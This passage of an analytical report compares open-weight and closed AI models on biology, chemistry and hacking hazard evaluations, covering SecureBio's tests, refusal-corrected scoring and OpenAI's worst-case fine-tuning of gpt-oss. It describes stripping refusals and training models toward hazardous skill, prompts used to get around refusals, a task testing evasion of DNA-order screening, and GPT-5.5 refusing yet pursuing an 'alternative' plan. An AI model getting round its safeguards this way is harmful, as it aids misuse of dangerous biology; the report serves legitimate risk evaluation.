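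Defenders still have at least as long as they did in July before an open-weight model matches a closed one, but they have to prepare for more capable attackers by then. A company with standard precautions could reasonably have assumed that GLM-5.2 did not threaten its whole network. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed an attack on that kind of network in three of ten runs. It did not complete an attack on the better-secured Zero Energy, so stronger security still made a difference against the best open-weight model AISI had tested.

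That protection may be temporary. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. Faisal reports that AISI expects open-weight models to match the skills of today's closed frontier models during 2027. If the lag is four to seven months after AISI's announcement on December 1, an open-weight model would reach that level between April and July. The forecast assumes that open-weight developers can make another large jump, and there has been only one so far.

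## How do open models compare on biology and chemistry?

Open-weight models score close to closed ones on biology and chemistry questions. However, there is far less evidence than for hacking, and very little of it concerns practical laboratory work. In April 2026, OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 outscored every open-weight model that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, had tested on its four sets of expert questions. SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for safety, later placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind the leading closed models. The AISI and CAISI assessments of Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro covered only hacking.

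### What the biology tests measure

SecureBio's best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of 322 questions about practical work in a virology laboratory. Many concern experiments that have gone wrong, and some include images. Answering the questions takes tacit knowledge, which scientists pick up in the lab and rarely write down. SecureBio chose methods that could be used for either research or misuse, and left out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material.

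Intelligibberish's *AI Labs Grade Their Own Biorisk Homework* (2026) summarises a review by Epoch AI's Anson Ho and Arden Berg of eight developers' biology tests. It reports that expert virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The score is low partly because SecureBio's multiple-response questions require a model or person to pick out every correct statement and no wrong ones. With five statements, a guess would succeed about one time in 32, compared with one in four on an ordinary question with four options.

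SecureBio built two text-only tests on the same pattern. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs, such as getting DNA into bacteria or detecting a protein in a sample. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work with a few pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse. A high HPCT score is more relevant to misuse than a high MBCT score, which shows general laboratory knowledge.

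World Class Bio (WCB) has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Models answer in their own words, and a grader checks each answer against lists of points it must and must not contain. According to its *2025 in Review*, SecureBio keeps WCB and the MBCT private, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the questions.

SecureBio also has two tests in which models work with software tools. Its *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes the first, ABC-Bench, as a test of what models can do rather than what they know. In one of its three tasks, the model writes code for a laboratory robot. In the other two, it designs DNA fragments, and one of these tests whether the model could get around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The second test, ABLE, has nine tasks that follow the steps of redesigning a protein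 with specialised biology software, from planning the work to choosing the most promising designs.

Most of this work happens on a computer, so even perfect scores would not show whether a model can help someone succeed in the laboratory. In a randomised trial, help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether laboratory novices completed a core set of tasks.

### Why a tie on older tests shows little

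Of the older tests, developers most often report WMDP, the multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, and LAB-Bench. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers biological sequences, laboratory protocols and research tools. Intelligibberish reports that Ho and Berg described both tests as "now largely saturated".

Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, gave the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP to two open-weight and two closed models.

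| Model | Type | Score on WMDP's biology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight, July 2026 | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open-weight, about April 2026 | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o | Closed, May 2024 | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed, 2026 | 26.4% |

Sonnet's score is low because a filter blocked most of the questions. The other three models scored within four percentage points of one another, although GPT-4o is more than two years older than Kimi K3. GPT-4, from 2023, had already scored 81.6% in the benchmark's original paper.

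These scores can't give a meaningful estimate of the lag between open and closed models. DeepSeek V4-Pro scores closest to GPT-4o, which would put it almost two years behind, but Kimi K3, released about three months after V4-Pro, would be ahead of every closed model in the table. The difference between V4-Pro and GPT-4o is also small enough to be chance. Kimi K3 already answers 89% of the questions correctly, and some of the rest may have faulty reference answers, so even a model that is much better at biology could score only slightly higher.

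Saturated WMDP scores show that the leading open-weight models have nearly all the knowledge the benchmark covers, and anyone can download these models. If a lack of that knowledge ever stopped people from misusing biology, it no longer does. But similar scores on WMDP can't show whether open-weight models are as good as closed ones at diagnosing a failed experiment, which the VCT was built to measure.

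### Why raw scores can put the wrong model ahead

Refusals distort biology scores more than hacking scores, because developers of closed models guard biology most heavily. If a model refuses a share r of the questions and answers a share c of the rest correctly, its raw score is

raw score = (1 − r) × c

SecureBio also reports c alone, which it calls the refusal-corrected score. The two scores can differ greatly. Claude Opus 4, a closed model from May 2025, refused over 90% of the HPCT, so its raw score would be below 10% even if all its answers were right. An open-weight model that answered every question and got 40% right would score at least 30 points higher. Yet on the questions it answered, Opus 4 did better than GPT-5.5, which scored 64.7%.

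The corrected score is also biased, because models don't refuse questions at random. In a hypothetical test, half the questions are routine and half are sensitive, and the closed model refuses all the sensitive ones.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Would get right, routine questions | 80% | 75% |
| Would get right, sensitive questions | 40% | 35% |
| True skill on the whole test | 60% | 55% |
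| Raw score | 40% | 55% |
| Refusal-corrected score | 80% | 55% |
| Score on the questions both models answered | 80% | 75% |

The closed model's true lead is five points. It is 15 points behind on the raw scores and 25 points ahead on the corrected scores because it refused to answer the harder half of the test. Comparing the two models only on questions that both answered gives the right gap here, but only because the gap is the same on the questions the closed model refused. Testers can't check that while the model is refusing them.

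Opus 4's lead on the HPCT could be an artefact of this kind, since it is based on less than a tenth of the test. SecureBio marks such results in its charts with faded points and a warning sign. Lower refusal rates can also affect comparisons. GPT-5.2 Pro has a corrected score of 63.2% on WCB but refused about 16% of the questions, so its raw score would be about 53%, roughly level with GPT-5.5 instead of ten points ahead.

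Correction can fail altogether, as it does for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The filter blocked 757 of the 1,273 WMDP questions, and Sonnet scored 65.1% on the other 516, 20 points below GPT-4o, a much older model. Even if Sonnet had answered every blocked question correctly, its total would have been 86%, still below Kimi K3's. Such a large gap in biology knowledge between Sonnet and GPT-4o is hard to believe. More likely, Sonnet itself declined some questions that got past the filter, or gave answers that the scoring software could not read. In either case, 65.1% is not a sound measure of its biology knowledge.

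The same problem can affect open-weight models when testers use the developer's own service. Agarwal found that Moonshot's service returned an empty answer to 93.1% of the WMDP questions, so Kimi K3 could have scored no more than about 7% there. The 88.9% score must therefore come from the published weights, which Agarwal ran through another company without Moonshot's filter. That score may still understate the model's ability, because Kimi's reasoning mode was switched off. Anyone who downloads the weights can also run them without the filter, so the unfiltered score is the relevant one for misuse.

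Independent testers can't remove a closed model's filters, and they may lose access for trying to measure hazardous knowledge. OpenAI revoked the key Agarwal was using after the biology tests, citing prohibited biological use. Fair comparisons therefore depend heavily on developers' cooperation. From April 2 to April 9, 2026, for example, OpenAI gave SecureBio two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with the biology filter turned off.

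### GPT-5.5 and the open-weight models of early 2026

GPT-5.5 refused almost none of the questions in SecureBio's four sets, so its scores need little or no correction for refusals. SecureBio tested the later of the two pre-release versions on all four sets and compared it with leading closed and open-weight models.

| Test | GPT-5.5's score | Questions GPT-5.5 refused | Models that did better on the questions they answered |
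|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 52.0% | None | None |
| MBCT | 56.2% | None | Claude Opus 4 |
| HPCT | 64.7% | 0.1% | Claude Opus 4, GPT-5.4 |
| WCB | 53.2% | 4.9% | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 |

Every model in the last column is closed, so the best open-weight model SecureBio had tested by then must have scored below 52.0% on the VCT and below GPT-5.5 on the other three tests. This is much better evidence of a gap than anything from WMDP because none of the four tests is saturated.

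The ranking does not cover later models. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 in early April, before Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and Moonshot released Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. Any of these may outperform GPT-5.5.

A ranking also doesn't show how many months open models lag behind closed ones, and on these tests even exact scores would give only a rough estimate. OpenAI's best score on the VCT rose by about eight points in the year after April 2025, when o3 scored 43.8%. At that pace, a lag of four to seven months, the range AISI found for hacking in July, would amount to only three to five points.

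Differences that small are hard to measure with 322 questions. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score a margin of error of 0.3 points, but that covers only the variation between repeated runs. A different set of 322 questions of the same kind would typically change the score by almost three points, equivalent to about four months of progress. The error is somewhat smaller when two models answer the same questions, but a single test can still show how far an open-weight model trails closed models only to within a few months.

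The closed models' scores also don't rise steadily with release date. On WCB, GPT-5.2 from December 2025 has a higher corrected score than GPT-5.5 from April 2026. If an open-weight model released in June 2026 equalled GPT-5.5 on WCB, its lag would be two months counting from GPT-5.5's release, but at least six months counting from the release of the first closed model to score that high.

Combining several tests reduces both problems. SecureBio's public dashboard has an aggregate score called the Bio Capabilities Index, built with the same method as Epoch AI's general index. The index covers more than three years of models from nine companies, and SecureBio runs every evaluation using the same standard process and settings. Epoch AI's hacking index has to combine scores that different organisations produced under different conditions, so SecureBio's index should be less biased by differences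 in testing.

Identical settings can still make a comparison unfair, as GLM-5.3's failed first run on ExploitBench in Japan showed. Such failures are less likely on plain questions than on long tasks. Images can also make a comparison unfair, because some open-weight models, including gpt-oss, accept only text. SecureBio therefore also reports scores for the part of the VCT that has no images.

The gap matters less when open and closed models both outperform experts. GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert who took the VCT, the MBCT and the HPCT. On WCB, only one person scored higher, and that person had answered just two questions. The earlier o3 had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own fields. An open-weight model a year behind GPT-5.5 on the VCT would be about level with o3, so it would still outperform most specialists.

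This also makes further progress harder to interpret. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* counts measuring models that exceed all human experts among the field's most pressing problems. If no expert can reliably answer a question, it is difficult to write a correct marking scheme for it, and a score gap between two such models may not reflect any difference in how much they could help a less skilled person.

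### Tasks done with tools

On ABC-Bench, GPT-5.5 equalled or beat GPT-5.4 on all three tasks and did better than the median human. It did not set a record on any of them, so these results, unlike those on the question sets, don't imply that closed models were ahead of open-weight ones. Some of its failures had nothing to do with biology, such as submitting programs with simple formatting errors.

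Refusals are harder to correct for when the model must carry out a task. GPT-5.5 refused 23% of its attempts at one ABC-Bench task in whole or in part, but it usually submitted a partly correct answer anyway. On ABLE, it refused most attempts at most of the tasks. In the planning task, it said every time that it was refusing, but often then researched an "alternative" plan that met many of the original criteria.

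SecureBio's corrected ABLE score for GPT-5.5 excludes every attempt that contains a refusal, even if the model went on to do the work. That left few attempts to analyse, and none for the planning task. The raw score measures skill no better, because it mixes attempts in which GPT-5.5 stopped with attempts in which it carried on. After correction, GPT-5.5 appeared about as good as other frontier models, but SecureBio warns that so little data supports few conclusions. An open-weight model that never refused would need no correction, but there would be no equally reliable closed-model score to compare it with.

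Three biologists also spent about 22 hours questioning the two versions of GPT-5.5. Given the samples and aims of a real project, the later version proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished follow-up study. But it misread a published paper and defended its reading until someone pointed out the mistake. The biologists could not find the limits of its virology knowledge because it often refused questions in two of their specialist fields. It was also difficult to compare with GPT-5.4 because the two models had different safeguards.

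These results leave a large uncertainty about how well open-weight models can plan and carry out long research projects. In hacking, they were closest to closed models on short tasks and fell further behind on long ones. If biology follows the same pattern, the question sets will make open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are on long projects. Biology may differ, though, because a person doing laboratory work can ask one question at a time and doesn't need a model that can work alone for hours.

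### SaferAI's assessment of GLM-5.2

SaferAI made the most direct comparison between a leading 2026 open-weight model and closed models on biology tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 "only a few months behind" GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks, so refusals did not lower its scores.

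SaferAI's phrase "a few months behind" can be read in two ways. It could mean that GLM-5.2 had roughly caught up with GPT-5.5, which would put the lag at under two months, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 less than two months before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. If SaferAI instead meant that GLM-5.2 performed like closed models from, say, three months before GPT-5.5, the lag would be nearly five months. Both readings are compatible with SecureBio's finding that GPT-5.5 was ahead of the open-weight models of early April.

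SaferAI's summary also gives a single figure, a lag of a few months, for biology and hacking together. AISI and CAISI had already found GLM-5.2 about four months behind in hacking, so the combined figure could come mainly from the hacking results. It is weak evidence that the lag in biology is the same.

Refusals may have lowered closed-model biology scores. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. If it also refused some biology tasks and SaferAI counted those as failures, the true gap in biological skill was larger than the measured one.

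CAISI's results suggest that whether GLM-5.2 refuses depends on the questions. GLM-5.2 refused nothing in SaferAI's tests, but it declined some of the sensitive biology questions in CAISI's private set. It answered those questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models tested. Publicly known tricks for getting around refusals often made its answers less detailed. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so these results can't establish how much knowledge GLM-5.2 has.

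### Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4-Pro and later models

Of CAISI's benchmarks, FrontierScience comes closest to testing biological skill, though it also covers chemistry and physics. CAISI ran only the short-answer olympiad problems and left out the open-ended ones, which resemble pieces of real research and would have been more relevant to laboratory work.

DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 73.5% on the olympiad problems, one point below GLM-5.2, and the three closed models scored between 79% and 83%. Each score has a standard error of about three points, so chance could explain GPT-5.5's lead over GLM-5.2 but is less likely to explain Mythos Preview's. These scores could also hide a weakness in biology alone. If a third of the problems were about biology, a model that scored 12 points lower on them would lose only four points overall.

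Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro brought open-weight hacking skill up to the level closed models had reached in the spring and early summer, but whether they made a similar jump in biology is unknown. Kimi K3's WMDP score shows only that the model has the basic knowledge, and the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI was about hacking. The September studies of GLM-5.3 by Fasano and colleagues and by CAISI were also about hacking, as were AISI's tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically on security tasks, so its progress in hacking is a poor guide to its progress in biology.

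Practical difficulties probably explain part of this imbalance. Testers can run a hacking test automatically and see whether the attack works. A good biology test needs specialists to write and check the questions, and the closed models used for comparison often refuse to answer them. Developers could provide some of the missing biology results themselves, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss on biology before release.

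### Chemistry

All of SecureBio's question sets are about biology, and most other evaluators combine chemistry with other subjects. GPQA-Diamond and FrontierScience each combine biology, chemistry and physics into one score. WMDP has a separate set of chemistry questions, but Agarwal ran only the biology questions and a separate hacking test.

A joint figure for biology and chemistry can overstate how well models do in chemistry. The summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that in "chemistry and biology" the best models now exceed the expert baseline on open-ended questions by up to 60%. The 60% comes from biology, where experts scored 38%, so the best model scored about 61%. In chemistry, where experts scored 48%, AISI describes models as "quickly catching up" with them.

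AISI's troubleshooting results have the same problem. On biology troubleshooting, human experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, which works out to about 83%. On chemistry troubleshooting, experts scored 38%, and AISI gives no separate figure for how far models exceed that.

The best comparison of open-weight and closed models on hazardous chemistry is by Jin and colleagues. DeepSeek V4-Pro narrowly beat GPT-5.5 on their 304 multiple-choice questions about specific hazards. Only 39 of the questions were about biology, so even a 20-point difference between two models on those would change the gap between their combined scores by less than three points. The combined result is therefore weak evidence about biology. A separate biology score would also be imprecise, typically off by about seven points, because it would rest on so few questions.

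DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 both came out in about April 2026, and V4-Pro scored 1.3 points higher on this test, so the measured lag is roughly zero. The true lag could be a few months, because the lead has a standard error of 2.6 points and GPT-5.5 may be up to about four points better. Across all the chemistry questions in the study, scores rose by about one point a month in the three years between GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-5.5. At that rate, a four-point gain would take about four months, or longer if progress has slowed as scores have risen.

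Multiple-choice questions, such as those in WMDP, can show that a model recognises the right answer, but not that it could guide someone through a difficult procedure. Some of AISI's tests, including the chemistry troubleshooting questions, come closer to measuring that ability. But AISI presents its results as trends at the frontier and says they are not meant to compare specific models or developers. There is no public comparison of open-weight and closed models on practical chemistry.

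## How did OpenAI test the worst case for gpt-oss?

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained copies of it to be as good as possible at hazardous biology and at hacking, and then tested them. It concluded that even a skilled misuser could not make gpt-oss more capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model from April 2025, in either area, and that gpt-oss would add little to what other open-weight models could already do in biology. OpenAI did not compare the copies with other open-weight models on hacking, and newer open-weight models have since scored well above them there.

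### Testing what a model could become

Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated a release's danger by how often the model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that this tests the wrong model, because someone who wants to misuse the model can remove its refusals and then train it in a hazardous subject.

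Gryphon Free Response, a biology test, asks for long answers about how someone might create a biological threat. The released gpt-oss refused to answer and scored zero. With its refusals removed, it scored 62.5%, about three times OpenAI's rough estimate of how human experts would score.

OpenAI tested the worst case by further training the finished model, a method it calls malicious fine-tuning. It first removed the model's refusals, which did not lower its general benchmark scores. It then made two specialist versions of the larger gpt-oss model, one trained on biology and web searching and the other on hacking puzzles. OpenAI kept its final hacking tests out of the training material and blocked websites that contained answers. It did not release either version.

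OpenAI assumed a misuser who has machine-learning expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. It also used its own training software, which is better than most misusers could get. The test did not cover richer actors. METR (2025), which reviewed the method, gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and publishes the new weights for others to build on.

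### The biology results

OpenAI used four main biology tests: Gryphon Free Response, Tacit Knowledge, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. Tacit Knowledge consists of multiple-choice questions on things people usually learn only by working in the field. In ProtocolQA, the model has to find the mistake in a published laboratory procedure. TroubleshootingBench is the same task with unpublished procedures that scientists wrote down from their own work.

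OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that does not refuse requests and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The percentages are from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

| Model | Tacit Knowledge | Gryphon Free Response | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss as released | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
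| gpt-oss, refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| The same, with web search | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| The same, with biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, no refusals, with web search | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| OpenAI's expert baseline | 80 | 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

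The fully trained gpt-oss was about level with o3 on the first two tests. (The text of the paper puts gpt-oss one point ahead on Tacit Knowledge, but o3 is ahead in the scores and in the release document, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).) gpt-oss was 11 points behind o3 on ProtocolQA and 6.5 behind on TroubleshootingBench. These two tests are closer to laboratory work, and all the models did worse than the experts on them.

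Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from web search. The biology training added only another 0.3 to 4.6 points. Either there was little left to gain or OpenAI's training material was not good enough, and the results can't show which. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their material was fairly small. They did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

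SecureBio ran its four question sets on gpt-oss. OpenAI used Perplexity Deep Research, an online service apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate what R1 could do with web search.

| Model | Virology (VCT) | Human pathogens (HPCT) | Molecular biology (MBCT) | World Class Bio (WCB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, refusals removed | 42.2 | 48.7 | 47.9 | 42.0 |
| The same, with web search and biology training | 36.4 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 47.9 |
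| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 43.0 | 26.7 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 44.8 | 50.6 | 44.3 | 43.1 |
| o3, no refusals, with web search | – | 49.0 | 47.5 | 54.8 |

On these tests, gpt-oss scored higher than o3 on human pathogens and molecular biology but lower on World Class Bio. Wallace and colleagues describe the two models as comparable here, though they conclude overall that gpt-oss underperforms o3. SecureBio also gave the models longer design tasks and had people question them by hand. On the whole, it found gpt-oss less reliable than o3 and its answers less deep.

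The fall in the virology score after more training is probably not meaningful. OpenAI used only the 101 questions without images, because gpt-oss can't read images. A score on so few questions is typically off by about five points.

### The hacking results

Further training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. On professional-level puzzles, with 12 attempts at each, the specialist version scored three points below o3. Its improvement over the released gpt-oss was small enough to be due to chance.

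OpenAI also ran the models on five small cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty. No model completed any of them without hints, so the ranges can't show whether gpt-oss was as good as o3.

Removing refusals and adding web search, the two steps that helped most in biology, did little for hacking. The released gpt-oss already never refused a hacking task. The specialist version didn't try to search the web in 74% of its attempts, and searching helped it make progress in only 4%.

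Most failures happened because the model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, or gave up too early on approaches that were working, not because it lacked hacking knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work on long tasks, and Wallace and colleagues think this is why practice on hacking puzzles added so little.

OpenAI also estimated what a misuser could achieve by trying again and again. It fitted the formula

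P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where P(k) is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α allows for the tendency of repeated attempts to fail in the same way. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. For example, a model with p = 20% has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 independent attempts, but only a 54% chance if α is 0.5.

By this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone privately searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live network would probably attract attention.

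### How far below "High" was it?

OpenAI adds safeguards when a model reaches the level of hazardous skill it calls "High". In biology, a model at this level could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High in both fields, so gpt-oss was too if it was weaker than o3.

This reasoning is stronger for hacking than for biology. No model could finish even an easy cyber range unaided, so OpenAI could have underestimated gpt-oss considerably and the conclusion would still hold. In biology there was less room for error. METR describes o3 as close to High and notes that it had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. In July 2025, OpenAI had also treated a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

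The biology conclusion therefore depended mostly on whether models could find mistakes in laboratory procedures. The fully trained gpt-oss scored 28.2% on ProtocolQA, which tests this, clearly below the experts' 54%. But OpenAI has not published the score at which it would call a model High. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can check that gpt-oss did worse than experts, but they can't check whether expert performance is the right threshold.

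### The argument from existing open models

OpenAI also concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. Withholding a model prevents little harm if people who would misuse it can already download an equally capable one, so Wallace and colleagues gave more weight to comparisons with existing models than OpenAI had in earlier releases.

The fully trained gpt-oss had the highest average score of the open-weight models on OpenAI's four tests, about four points above DeepSeek R1. But a misuser could use a different model for each task. Compared with the best existing open-weight model on each test, gpt-oss led by an average of about two points. It was 1.1 points ahead on Tacit Knowledge, 4.4 ahead on ProtocolQA and 7.3 ahead on TroubleshootingBench, but 5.3 behind on Gryphon Free Response.

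The comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added. OpenAI used special prompts to get around the other open-weight models' refusals, but it didn't give them web search or further training, and with both they might have caught up. Still, gpt-oss had its largest leads on the two laboratory tests, which were also the most important for deciding whether it was High. Its lead on TroubleshootingBench was statistically significant even without the extra training. So "added little" fits the biology results as a whole, but it fits less well for the skill that most concerned OpenAI.

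For hacking, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, so it had no evidence on whether the release would advance open-weight models. CAISI's later results suggest that the release may have done so. On Cybench, gpt-oss beat Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that came out three months after it, but it did not on CVE-Bench.

Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to use. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are several times larger and need more hardware. A model that is no more capable than existing ones could still give more people access to the same capabilities if it is easier to run. Wallace and colleagues mention ease of use as a factor they did not measure.

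A more basic problem is that the baseline changes as competitors release new models. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking when they came out partway through the work. On Tacit Knowledge, the fully trained gpt-oss was seven points ahead of DeepSeek R1 but only one point ahead of Kimi K2, so within weeks a competitor's release had made the release of gpt-oss look less significant.

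Suppose each new open-weight model scores three points higher than the best one before it, and every developer considers three points too small to matter. After ten releases the best score has risen by 30 points, although no developer would say it had made a significant advance. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and say developers should also consider the absolute level of risk.

A fixed limit would stop this process, so the argument from existing models is safe only together with the first conclusion, that gpt-oss was below High. If another open-weight model had already passed that level, a developer could use the comparison alone to justify releasing an equally dangerous one. The limit also has to stay fixed, which outsiders can't easily check while OpenAI keeps its thresholds private.

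### What the outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review a draft of the method. By OpenAI's count, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as high urgency. It added training material on finding mistakes in procedures and created a troubleshooting test whose answers are not online. It also reported refusals separately from failures of skill, stated more clearly what resources the misuser would have, and tried stronger software for running the model on hacking tasks.

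OpenAI declined three high-urgency recommendations.

| Recommendation | OpenAI's reason for declining |
|---|---|
| On every test, generate several answers and keep the best | It had tried this on some tests and expected little gain from repeating it on the rest |
| Stop using ProtocolQA to decide whether a model is High, because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly | ProtocolQA measured something that the other tests did not |
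| Estimate how much an open-weight model adds for someone who uses closed models and gets refusals | Closed models rarely refused the mostly harmless questions in these tests, so the result would not say much about malicious tasks |

The last of these would have come closest to measuring what someone misusing the model gains from an open release. OpenAI is probably right that its existing tests could not answer that question, but this is also a limitation of the tests.

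METR made 17 of the recommendations. It considers five of its six high-urgency recommendations implemented. It considers the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for High, only partly addressed. OpenAI carried out only two of METR's six suggestions for additional tests. The review's rules had already excluded anything that would take more than 14 business days.

METR reviewed the method but did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to how the draft and the published paper differed on the criteria for High. METR says its conclusions did not change.

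### What has changed since August 2025

Open-weight models have since far surpassed these hacking results. In July 2026, AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 performed on par with closed models much newer than o3, and Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones. OpenAI's view of closed models had already changed by December 2025, four months after the gpt-oss release, when it warned that its upcoming models were likely to pose a "high" cybersecurity risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

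In biology, newer open-weight models have probably passed gpt-oss too, but the evidence is indirect. SaferAI placed one of them, GLM-5.2, close behind GPT-5.5, which came out a year after o3. The best closed models have certainly improved. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives that model 68% on World Class Bio, compared with 54.8% for o3 and 47.9% for the fully trained gpt-oss. The comparison is rough because the test has grown from 70 questions in 2025 to 96.

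OpenAI did not repeat the procedure for its next open-weight release, gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models published in October 2025 that sort content according to a written policy. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) explains that OpenAI made them from gpt-oss without adding any biology or hacking data, and that the earlier worst-case results therefore still applied. This is reasonable because someone seeking to misuse the models could already start from gpt-oss itself, but the same reasoning would not apply to a model with new underlying weights.

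The method is harder for other developers to use. OpenAI had a stronger closed model to compare with and could switch off that model's refusals. A company that makes only open-weight models usually has neither advantage, but it could still train its own model further and compare the result with human experts or other open-weight models.

Hacking practice had only a small effect on gpt-oss, which suggests that AISI and CAISI missed little by not training open-weight models further for their 2026 hacking tests. But newer models may gain more from such training. After Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on security tasks, it did far better than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, though other changes to the model may have contributed, and Z.ai may have trained on a much larger scale than OpenAI did.

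## What do other open developers' release documents report?

OpenAI published far more about hazards for gpt-oss than did the other open-weight developers whose reporting outsiders have examined. As of June 2025, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral had apparently released nothing on biological risk, and Meta had given almost no detail. Z.ai published no hacking results for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Two months later it reported three hacking tests for GLM-5.3 and held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking skill.

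### What each developer disclosed

The broadest comparison comes from Epoch AI, where Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed eight developers. Their standard for disclosure was low: a developer only had to give a line or two about the method and results of a biology test. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had met it for at least some models. Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI had not said whether they ran such tests at all. (xAI had written in a draft policy that it had "examined utilizing" four tests, without saying whether it used them.)

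These companies may have run tests that they didn't disclose. The review also predates DeepSeek V4, Mistral Large 4 and Alibaba's 2026 Qwen models, so it is evidence of what the companies disclosed in 2025 but only weak evidence of what they disclosed later.

Meta had gone further than the other open-weight developers. For Llama 3 it ran an uplift trial, but only in text, so it did not measure hands-on laboratory skill. For Llama 4, released in April 2025, Meta reported testing whether the model would help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Ho and Berg found no results or other details of these tests, except that they included red teaming, in which people try to draw harmful output from a model.

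Z.ai's published results for GLM-5.2 compared the model with closed models on coding, but reported nothing on hacking, on safeguards, or on whether outsiders could hijack the model by planting instructions in emails and documents. CAISI compared them with its own results, which are dated July 8, 2026, three weeks after the weights became available to download. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

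| Release | Hazard tests the developer reported | Closed models used for comparison | Refusals during testing | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI), August 2025 | Biology and hacking | o3 | Removed for the main tests | OpenAI released it after concluding that it was below its "High" level |
| Llama 4 (Meta), April 2025 | Weapons-related tests, without results | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
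| DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral models up to June 2025 | None on biology that Ho and Berg knew of | – | – | – |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai), June 2026 | None on hacking or safeguards | – | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai), August 2026 | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated | Z.ai delayed the weights by two weeks |

In October, Moonshot went further than Z.ai by measuring Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill before and after deliberately reducing it.

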